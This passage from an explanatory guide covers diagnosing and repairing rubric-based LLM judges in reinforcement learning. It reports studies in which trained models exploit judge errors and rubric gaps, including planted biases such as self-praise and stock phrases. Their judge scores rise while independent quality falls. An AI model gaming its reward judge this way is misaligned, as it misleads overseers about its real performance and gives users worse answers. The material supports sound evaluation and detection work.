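The rate could rise without the judge making any more mistakes. Suppose the shop's judge wrongly credits 30 new criteria at every checkpoint. If the chatbot also makes 70 real improvements, the rate is 30 percent, and if real improvements later fall to 20, the rate is 60 percent. But the total scores suggest that wrong credits did accumulate. In the weak-judge medical run, the training judge's score kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 at step 250 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. Scores on HealthBench, a medical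 benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar pattern under the weak judge, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 and then falling to 0.277. Under the strong judge, they reached 0.316.

Yang, Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger judge. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by the training judge climbed to 72 percent. They point out that a fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the possibility that the stronger judge's own errors change as the answers change.

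### How far to trust the panel

The first comparison counts every disagreement between the training judge and the panel as the training judge's error, so it depends on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's verdicts against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for passes and fails and is 100 when a judge matches the experts perfectly.

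| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel, counting only unanimous rejections as fails | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The weak judge matches the experts less well than the panel does, which supports the finding about the weak judge. But the strong judge matches them about as well as the panel does. These figures therefore give little reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with the strong judge, and some of the strong judge's 15 to 28 percent may be the panel's mistakes. The experts labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which no one had trained against these judges.

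A panel may be less accurate on answers from a model in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, with enough training, models as weak as Llama-3.1-8B can find patterns that mislead much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. If a pattern also misleads the panel, its effect is counted as real improvement when the exploitation rate is calculated.

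Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's own prompt, sampled ten answers to each question, and calculated

gap = (average log-probability of the answers without the rubric) − (the same average with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model's ordinary behaviour becomes more like its behaviour when it can read the rubric. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so the researchers could have used it to decide when to stop. The gap can't be used to identify which criteria the judge is misapplying.

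This experiment also shows that the model was capable of meeting the criteria. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score from training against the weak judge (0.379).

### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs into three groups of similar size. The examples here are from the shop.

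- **Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion (36.0 percent).** Most of these are missing conjuncts, such as a reply that gives the return period but not the receipt when the criterion requires both.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6 percent).** The reply asks the customer to "bring everything you need", and the judge infers that this mentions the receipt.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4 percent).** The reply says that electronics have their own returns rules, and the judge accepts this as stating the period because the topic is right.

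The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

The first group is the clearest evidence against the judge. The grading prompt required every judge to pass a criterion only if all its parts held, with an exception for lists of examples, so partial credit contradicts the prompt. The other two groups probably include undecided cases, because a criterion often doesn't specify how close a paraphrase must be. The sorting could not have revealed these cases, because GPT-5.4, itself a panel member, had to diagnose each case in one sentence beginning "The verifier failed because it".

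### The same judges with and without the rubric

For the second comparison, the panel judged pairs of answers to 500 medical questions, one from the original model and one from the model at the end of training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

The training judge's errors can't explain this reversal, because the panel made both comparisons. The panel judged that the trained model satisfied more of the rubric. Among the 432 questions where both comparisons had a majority winner, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304, while the opposite happened on 8.

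Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues connect the pattern to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6 percent was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

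A rubric can easily reward merits more thoroughly than it penalizes faults, because its writer cannot anticipate every fault. If nothing in the rubric penalizes additions, a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion and little risk of losing points.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not retrain with a different share of penalties, so they can't show that the missing penalties caused the decline. They also trained only once in each setting.

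### Does the dissent prove a gap?

The judges without the rubric still had a specification. Their prompt listed five qualities, including conciseness, and instructed them to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The second comparison therefore replaces one specification with another, and its result depends on whether the new one is closer to the intent. With a prompt that listed only thoroughness, the judges might have favoured the trained model.

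Length may also account for part of the lower factual score. The scale counted false claims, and an answer with five or more got the lowest rating. Answers that met more of the "should contain" criteria had more false claims, but no larger a share of their claims was false. With the same share of errors, an answer nearly three times as long has nearly three times as many. A doctor could reasonably see the extra errors as worse for the patient or as an acceptable drawback of a fuller answer.

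Judges without a rubric can also disagree completely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with other models and gave its judges no rubric at all. The figures are the shares of pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
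| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, an evaluator would see no sign of a gap using only the first judge, and a severe gap using only the second. The evaluator couldn't tell from either result what the shop, or a patient, wants.

Human labels could resolve this if they measured the rubric's intent and its text separately. Clinicians would first choose the better answer in each pair without knowing which model wrote it, then mark which criteria each answer met. If they preferred the original answers but agreed that the trained ones met more criteria, the rubric would have a gap. If they preferred the trained answers, the judges' own taste would be at fault. If they found that the trained answers did not meet the criteria, the panel would have misapplied the rubric.

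*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to this test. After training on a medical rubric, a Qwen model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On other criteria, written by physicians and never used in training, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores, so the difference came from the criteria. A general bias against long answers doesn't explain the drop well, because cutting the answers by 42 percent didn't change the second score.

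To test the proposed mechanism, the shop could first add criteria to the rubric that penalize false and irrelevant statements, then rescore the existing answers. If the trained chatbot still won, either the penalties would be too weak or the judge would be missing the faults. If it lost, the shop could train a new chatbot on the longer rubric with the same judge. Only a better chatbot after that training would show that the missing penalties had caused the harm. Mahmoud and colleagues list adding negative criteria as a next step.

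They do have a weaker version of this evidence from HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5 percent of their weight on avoiding faults. On these questions, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it in 33.0 percent of the cases with clear winners, compared with 70.4 percent in the main test. The lower rate fits their account, but the questions were also different, and the model's answers lengthened less on them.

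*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that missing criteria are not the whole explanation and blames the weighted sum, which lets easy criteria make up for a critical one. Grouping the existing criteria without rewording them, and giving credit for a group only if every criterion in it held, recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit for faults such as delaying urgent care, raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Both explanations fault the specification, since the formula is part of it, but fixing the weighted sum requires changing the formula rather than adding criteria.

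The same researchers also looked for such weaknesses before training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. This is a planted-defect test of the whole reward, so a small change in reward can come from either the judge or the weights.

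### Planting known faults in the judge

In all these runs, nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the fault themselves. Their system, CHERRL, is a positive control, a test on a case whose answer the researchers already know. It calculates the reward as

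reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from a judge that applies the rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature that the rubric doesn't mention, and to 0 otherwise. The bonus is therefore a known judge error that researchers can track separately from the clean score.

They planted four preferences, one at a time, while training Qwen3-4B on general instructions (VerInstruct) and on health questions (HealthBench). They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers.

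| Planted preference | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Warm or reassuring closing | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Three-part format | Step 301 | Not exploited |
| Praise of the answer itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Six of the eight preferences led to exploitation. Wang and colleagues suggest the features favored by the other two were too rare in their settings for the model to discover in time. As in Lyu and colleagues' run with an unmodified model, the lack of exploitation did not mean the judge was sound.

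How soon each exploited preference took hold depended on whether its feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary training discouraged it at first. Features that were about equally common in both spread much sooner. This ordering held within each dataset, but each dataset had only three cases. Preferences also took hold sooner with a larger bonus. On HealthBench, the preference for certain words took hold at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0.

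The model sometimes improved even when it exploited a planted bias. It scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, training with a bonus for certain words raised it to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. An evaluator who compared only the scores before and after training would have considered the run with the word bonus a success.

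### Finding the fault from the training log

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training log for exploitation. It has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and then narrows down when the change began.

The better of its two versions detected exploitation in all six runs. Its date fell within the researchers' range of plausible dates in four runs and missed by five or six steps in the other two. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six but dated them less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. A friendly closing, for example, looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one.

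The agent was better at finding when exploitation began than at naming its cause. In the HealthBench run with a bonus for certain words, it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but labelled the problem as length inflation. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Testing the agent on the two unexploited runs would have been an obvious way to measure one.

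CHERRL confirms that a second score can expose a faulty judge, provided the second score is sound. Two of the researchers compared the clean score with their own ratings of answers from 24 training steps, and the average difference was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. But CHERRL does not validate the exploitation rate of Mahmoud and colleagues, because it adds its bonus after the judge has scored the rubric, and a comparison of verdicts on individual criteria would miss that bonus.

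CHERRL also tests only the judge's side. To test the specification, the shop could reuse its planted gap by training the chatbot without the receipt criterion and scoring it with the full rubric. *Checking the Checkers* mentions a study in which incomplete rubrics lowered a trained model's scores only gradually, while reversing the criteria cut them from 23.4 to 2.9.

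## Combining the tests and choosing a repair

Each of the tests so far leaves a doubt that another can reduce. A judge swap doesn't show which judge read the text correctly, for example, and a specification swap doesn't show whether the old text already ruled an answer out. An evaluator who has collected some false accepts can run the tests in this order, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

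1. Two people read each false accept against the text and determine S.
2. The unchanged judge scores the same answers again under the unchanged text.
3. The same judge scores them under a repaired text.
4. A second judge scores them under the original text.
5. The second judge scores them under the repaired text.
6. An attacker looks for new bad answers against each of the four combinations of text and judge.

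At the shop, two employees can read a hundred short replies in an afternoon. The rerun takes even less work, but it comes after the reading because its results are hard to interpret until someone knows which replies the specification rules out. The specification swap comes before the judge swap because an employee can rewrite a criterion in an hour, while a stronger judge usually costs more for every answer it scores. Fresh attacks come last because each new answer needs a reference check.

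Sometimes reading the false accepts against the specification is enough to choose the repair. If 90 of the 100 meet the specification, the shop has to rewrite it whatever the other tests show. The readers should also note which fault makes each answer bad, because a judge may reject the answer for a different fault. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a review of ten clinical notes on which two LLM-based graders had reached opposite conclusions about omitted facts. Three of the notes were flagged only by the grader that judged each note as a whole, and two of those flags could have come from a defect that the reviewing clinician wasn't asked about.

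### Why a second scoring looks better

Suppose each of the shop's bad replies has a 60 percent chance of passing each time the judge scores it. The shop keeps the replies that pass and scores them again. Only 60 percent pass this time, although nobody has changed the text or the judge. If the shop had rewritten the text in between, it might have credited the rewrite with a 40-point improvement.

Usually some replies are more likely to pass than others. The share that passes again is then

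rerun rate = (average of p²) / (average of p)

where p is a reply's chance of passing, and the averages cover all the bad replies, including those the judge rejected. Suppose 100 replies pass 90 percent of the time and 900 pass 10 percent of the time. The first scoring passes 90 of each kind, so the shop keeps 180. The second passes 81 of the first kind and 9 of the second, or half of the 180. The judge is as lenient as before, and if the shop rescored all 1,000 replies, about 180 would pass again.

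The same thing happens when a second judge does the rescoring. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had a second LLM judge re-examine 140,000 failures that its first judges had flagged. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second judge failed to confirm 94 percent of them. The first judges would probably not have confirmed all of them on a second pass either, so the 94 percent includes both real differences between judges and the ordinary instability of each judge's verdicts.

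A rerun baseline separates the two. When Qin and colleagues repeated their procedure on 22 tasks with identical rubrics, 3 of the 22 exploit verdicts changed. In Rhodes's search, judges who had split on a case agreed 37 percent of the time on a rerun with the same checklist. Averages are more stable than single verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 cases per task ten times. The confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but models next to each other in the ranking typically differed by about the same amount.

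Selecting hard tasks has the same effect as selecting false accepts. Qin and colleagues chose their 45 hard tasks because of earlier failures. When they drew new rubrics for these tasks from three Claude models, the exploit rates fell from 71 to 63 percent, from 96 to 82 percent and from 98 to 82 percent. Rates this close to 100 percent also have little room to rise, so the falls don't show what would happen to a generator with a lower rate.

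A specification swap needs a second baseline, because any change of wording can shift some verdicts. In their reliability tests, Roy and colleagues had a model paraphrase each criterion without adding or removing requirements. The shop could paraphrase its original text the same way. If the paraphrase stops nearly as many false accepts as the repair does, the repair's new requirement probably isn't what helps.

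### Changing the text, the judge and both

The cleanest comparison uses bad answers that nobody selected by their verdicts. Suppose the shop collects 200 bad replies from its chatbot and its attackers. A reference check has confirmed that each is bad, and the shop keeps them all, whether or not the judge accepted them. An employee has written the repaired text from a different set of replies. The two judges then accept these numbers:

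| | Current judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96 (48%) | 80 (40%) |
| Repaired text | 44 (22%) | 12 (6%) |

The average effect of each change is the mean of its gains in the two rows or columns:

text: ((48 − 22) + (40 − 6)) / 2 = (26 + 34) / 2 = 30 points

judge: ((48 − 40) + (22 − 6)) / 2 = (8 + 16) / 2 = 12 points

The text matters more than the judge, but the averages don't show that the effect of repairing the text depends on the judge. The repair removes 26 points with the current judge and 34 with the stronger one, a difference of 8 points that statisticians call an interaction. It probably arises because even a stronger judge has to accept every reply that the original text allows. The repaired text rules those replies out, but the current judge sometimes misapplies the new requirements. Making both changes removes 42 points, which is more than the sum of the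 26 that the repair removes alone and the 8 that the stronger judge removes alone.

The stronger judge gains 8 points with the original text and 16 with the repaired text. If the shop had tested it only with the original text, the shop might have decided that the judge wasn't worth its price.

An interaction can also make the combined gain smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Suppose the four rates were 48 percent with neither change, 20 percent with either one alone and 16 percent with both. Rewording the specification would lower the rate by 28 points with the current judge but only 4 with the stronger one. This could happen if the new wording mainly repeats instructions that the current judge tends to miss. The shop could then make only the cheaper change.

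As in the specification swap, all four combinations should also score a set of good replies.

The 6 percent applies only to these 200 replies, and the attackers wrote theirs without seeing the repaired text. Suppose new attackers read it and get 20 percent of their bad replies past the stronger judge. That would not contradict the 6 percent, because the fixed set shows what caused the old failures, while the new attacks show how vulnerable the shop still is. Each combination should get the same number of attempts and the same reference check, because changing the check alone raised one exploit rate from 33 to 76 percent in Qin and colleagues' oracle swap.

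MagicSchool's repair shows that changing several parts of an evaluator at once makes it hard to tell which change helped. Rohlfs and colleagues softened the rubrics for many of the company's 21 evaluators, chose a judge model for each, and had most judges score an answer several times and fail it only if every run failed it. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags before the repair, of which 24 were correct, and 88 afterwards, of which 43 were correct. The improvement is large, even though the team checked the two sets of flags in slightly different ways.

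Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show how much any one change contributed. In an early trial on three evaluators, using three runs instead of one with the same rubrics cut flags by about 40 percent. Five evaluators ended up with a single run, so their gains came from the rubric, the model or both. The team's records suggested that the rubrics were the main cause, and a 2 by 2 comparison on a few evaluators could have tested this.

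### How sure the shop can be

The four combinations score the same replies, so the shop should compare the verdicts reply by reply. Under the original text, the stronger judge accepts 16 fewer bad replies than the current one. Suppose the stronger judge rejects 30 bad replies that the current judge accepts, and accepts 14 that the current judge rejects. McNemar's test uses only these 44 disagreements. If the two judges were equally lenient, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 would occur about 2 percent of the time. A 60 to 44 split would have the same net difference of 16, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14 percent of the time.

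With n disagreements, of which k go the less common way, the exact two-sided probability is

p = 2 × (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. In Qin and colleagues' main test, the attacker exploited GPT-5.6 Sol's rubrics on 15 of 150 tasks and DeepSeek V4-Flash's on 25. On 12 tasks it exploited only DeepSeek's rubric, and on 2 only Sol's, so p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.09.

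However, this was one of six comparisons. Qin and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so they did not count the difference as significant. A team that tries ten rewrites and reports only the best one has the same multiple-comparisons problem.

Small samples leave wide margins of error. If a judge accepts 30 of 60 bad replies, the 95 percent interval for its true acceptance rate is about 38 to 62 percent. If it accepts 120 of 240, the interval is about 44 to 56 percent, so halving the width takes four times as many replies. Even a perfect result can be weak evidence, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* shows with an interval of 0 to 32.4 percent for 0 out of 8.

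Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. For each of the 200 replies, the shop can subtract the text's effect with the current judge from its effect with the stronger judge. Suppose the result is +1 for 42 replies, −1 for 26 and 0 for 132. The average, 0.08, is the interaction of 8 points, and its 95 percent margin is also about 8 points. The true interaction could be anywhere from almost nothing to 16 points.

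These calculations treat the replies as independent. If 200 replies rely on only 15 tricks, the shop has much less information than 200 independent replies would give it. It can allow for this by grouping the replies by trick and resampling whole groups when it calculates its intervals. Zhu did the same with 180 science answers to only 13 questions.

### Dividing the variance among judges, rubrics and runs

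The 2 by 2 comparison concerns two particular texts and two particular judges. The shop may also want to know how much its scores would change with any other judge, another employee's rubric or another run. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, treats each of these as a source of variation, called a facet, and estimates how much variance each one adds. In its simplest form,

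score = overall mean + answer + judge + rubric + run + remainder

where each term is a deviation from the mean, and the remainder includes interactions.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, applied the theory to MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 questions. Five models answered the questions, and the same five models judged the answers. If one of the five judges, chosen at random, scores one answer to each question, the variance of a model's average score is

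V = (q + g + e) / n + j

Here q is the variance between questions, g the variance between repeated answers to the same question, e the remaining variance, j the variance between judges and n the number of questions. For GPT-5.2's answers, V = (0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564) / 80 + 0.339 = 0.355, more than 95 percent of which comes from differences between judges. Using ten times as many questions would shrink the first term from 0.016 to 0.0016 but leave the judge term at 0.339. Splitting the questions evenly among all five judges removes their average differences without extra calls.

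Averaging over graders also makes scores more repeatable. If one grader's reliability is R, the reliability of an average over k similar graders is kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of legal grading, cites a 1968 study in which one law professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58 and the average of 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96, which matches the formula.

CyclicJudge doesn't vary the rubric. To add the rubric as a facet, the shop could have three employees each write one, and have two judges score the same replies three times under each rubric. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) describes a similar design that crosses models with three families of prompts. It calculates one coefficient for relative reliability, which matters for ranking answers, and another for absolute reliability, which matters for a pass mark. A judge that takes five points off every reply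 leaves the ranking unchanged but may fail some good replies.

The method measures disagreement, so it misses errors that all the judges share. In CyclicJudge's model, a shared bias becomes part of the overall mean. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that such errors are common. When Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, was most confident and wrong, 96 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50 percent would have matched. Adding more judges of the same kind would not reveal these errors, some of which may reflect rating conventions that the rubrics left out.

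The theory also treats rubrics as samples from a wider population. The shop's repaired rubric isn't a random sample, because an employee wrote it to fix a known fault. A large variance between rubrics would show that the choice of rubric matters, but the shop would still need labelled answers to find out which rubric is better.

### Why reliability figures cannot replace correct labels

A middling reliability coefficient does not show that the judge is mediocre, because a perfect judge can produce nearly the same value. KR-20, one of the coefficients an evaluator can calculate from the judge's verdicts alone, measures how far the verdicts on different checklist items rise and fall together across answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu calculated it for the 180 science answers and got 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct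 ones.

The KR-20 coefficient depends heavily on which answers the judge scores. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.72 percent, it ranged from 0.01, when all the answers were of similar quality, to 0.68, when they varied widely. A simulated judge that got 20 percent of its verdicts wrong on varied answers had a coefficient of 0.457, slightly higher than the 0.451 of a judge that got 10 percent wrong on more uniform answers.

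*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a different coefficient and treats a low value as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that this coefficient also falls when the answers are similar in quality. Comparing judges on the same answers avoids that problem, but a coefficient such as KR-20 can still rise when a judge makes several errors in the same direction on one answer.

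Correct labels are much more useful for diagnosis. Checked against them, Haiku accepted 10.4 percent of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. An evaluator would know to look at those five first and to expect false accepts rather than false rejects.

An evaluator without labels can still measure how much the judge depends on the wording of its instructions. Zhu proposes giving the judge several paraphrases of the instructions while keeping the answers and checklists the same. Repeating one prompt isn't a substitute, because a judge that makes the same mistakes each time still gets a perfect coefficient. In a pilot that repeated one prompt on 20 answers, the judge gave identical scores both times, for a coefficient of 1.000. Three paraphrases are probably too few,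 because in Zhu's simulations of one judge, the middle 90 percent of studies gave coefficients from 0.67 to 0.99. Zhu has not yet run the paraphrase design on a real judge.

### Matching the results to a repair

When the reading points to a judge error, a further probe can help the shop choose a repair. The task-solving probe tests whether the judge can do the task at all. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a narrower probe for judges that call a claim supported or refuted when the correct verdict is "conflicting". In a fresh context, each judge receives only the claim and the evidence, and must quote any passage that supports or refutes the claim. If it quotes both kinds, it can recognise the conflict, so its instructions for reaching a verdict need revision. If it finds only one kind, it has probably misread the evidence, and a stronger judge may help more.

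| Result | Likely cause | Remaining doubt | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies meet the text, both judges accept them, and the repaired text stops them | Specification gap | The new text may cover only the known faults | Add the missing requirement or change the weights |
| The text rules out bad replies, the current judge accepts them on every run, and another judge rejects them | Judge error | The other judge may have a different reason | Change the judge, its prompt or its procedure |
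| The text rules out bad replies, but both judges accept them | Shared judge error | Both judges may lack evidence | Have the judge solve the task first, or use code or a person |
| The verdict changes between identical runs | Unstable judge | The text may leave the case open | Take a majority of several runs |
| Informed readers disagree about a reply | Undecided case | One reader may have made a mistake | Have the authors choose a reading and add an example |
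| The verdict becomes correct once the judge has the policy | Missing evidence | A longer prompt may cause other errors | Supply the evidence or allow "cannot assess" |
| Good replies fail because they don't meet the text | Excessive demand | A looser text may let bad replies through | Loosen the requirement and rescore the bad replies |
| Good replies fail although they meet the text | Judge error | The judge may lack evidence | Tell the judge not to add requirements, or replace it |
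| Each change helps more when the other is in place | Weak text and weak judge | The interaction may be due to chance | Change both |

One set of false accepts will often match several rows, so the shop should start with the cause that accounts for the most cases or does the most harm. If the rule itself leaves a case open, someone with authority has to decide what the rule should mean before an editor can fix the wording.

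### Testing the repair

After a repair, the shop should rescore bad replies that the repair's author never saw, together with good replies, including unusual ones such as "Your last day to return them is 14 May." Similarly, German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the model answer. Nagl found no automatic legal grader that researchers had tested with such solutions.

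A set of severe failures is useful for checking a judge after any change that makes it more lenient. Rohlfs and colleagues wrote 570 such failures, and the final evaluators caught them all. But the smallest group had only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5 percent. For the largest group, with 79 cases, the lower limit is 95.4 percent. The larger benchmark of 2,482 cases is weaker evidence that the repair will work on new cases, because the team had already used it to choose its rubrics and judges.

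The shop should then attack the repaired combination again. It should show the attacker the earlier attempts and the repairs made since, as Yang and colleagues do, so that the attacker can look for variants the new text still allows. The shop should also check what else the repair changed, since Roy and colleagues' rewrites lowered the fool rate but made judges agree somewhat less.

Finally, the shop should keep a fixed set of labelled replies and rescore it whenever the text, the prompt or the judge model changes. At MagicSchool, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in one day. The team investigated and found that the answers were no worse and that a vendor had upgraded the judge model. Rescoring a labelled set that day would have pointed to the judge much sooner.
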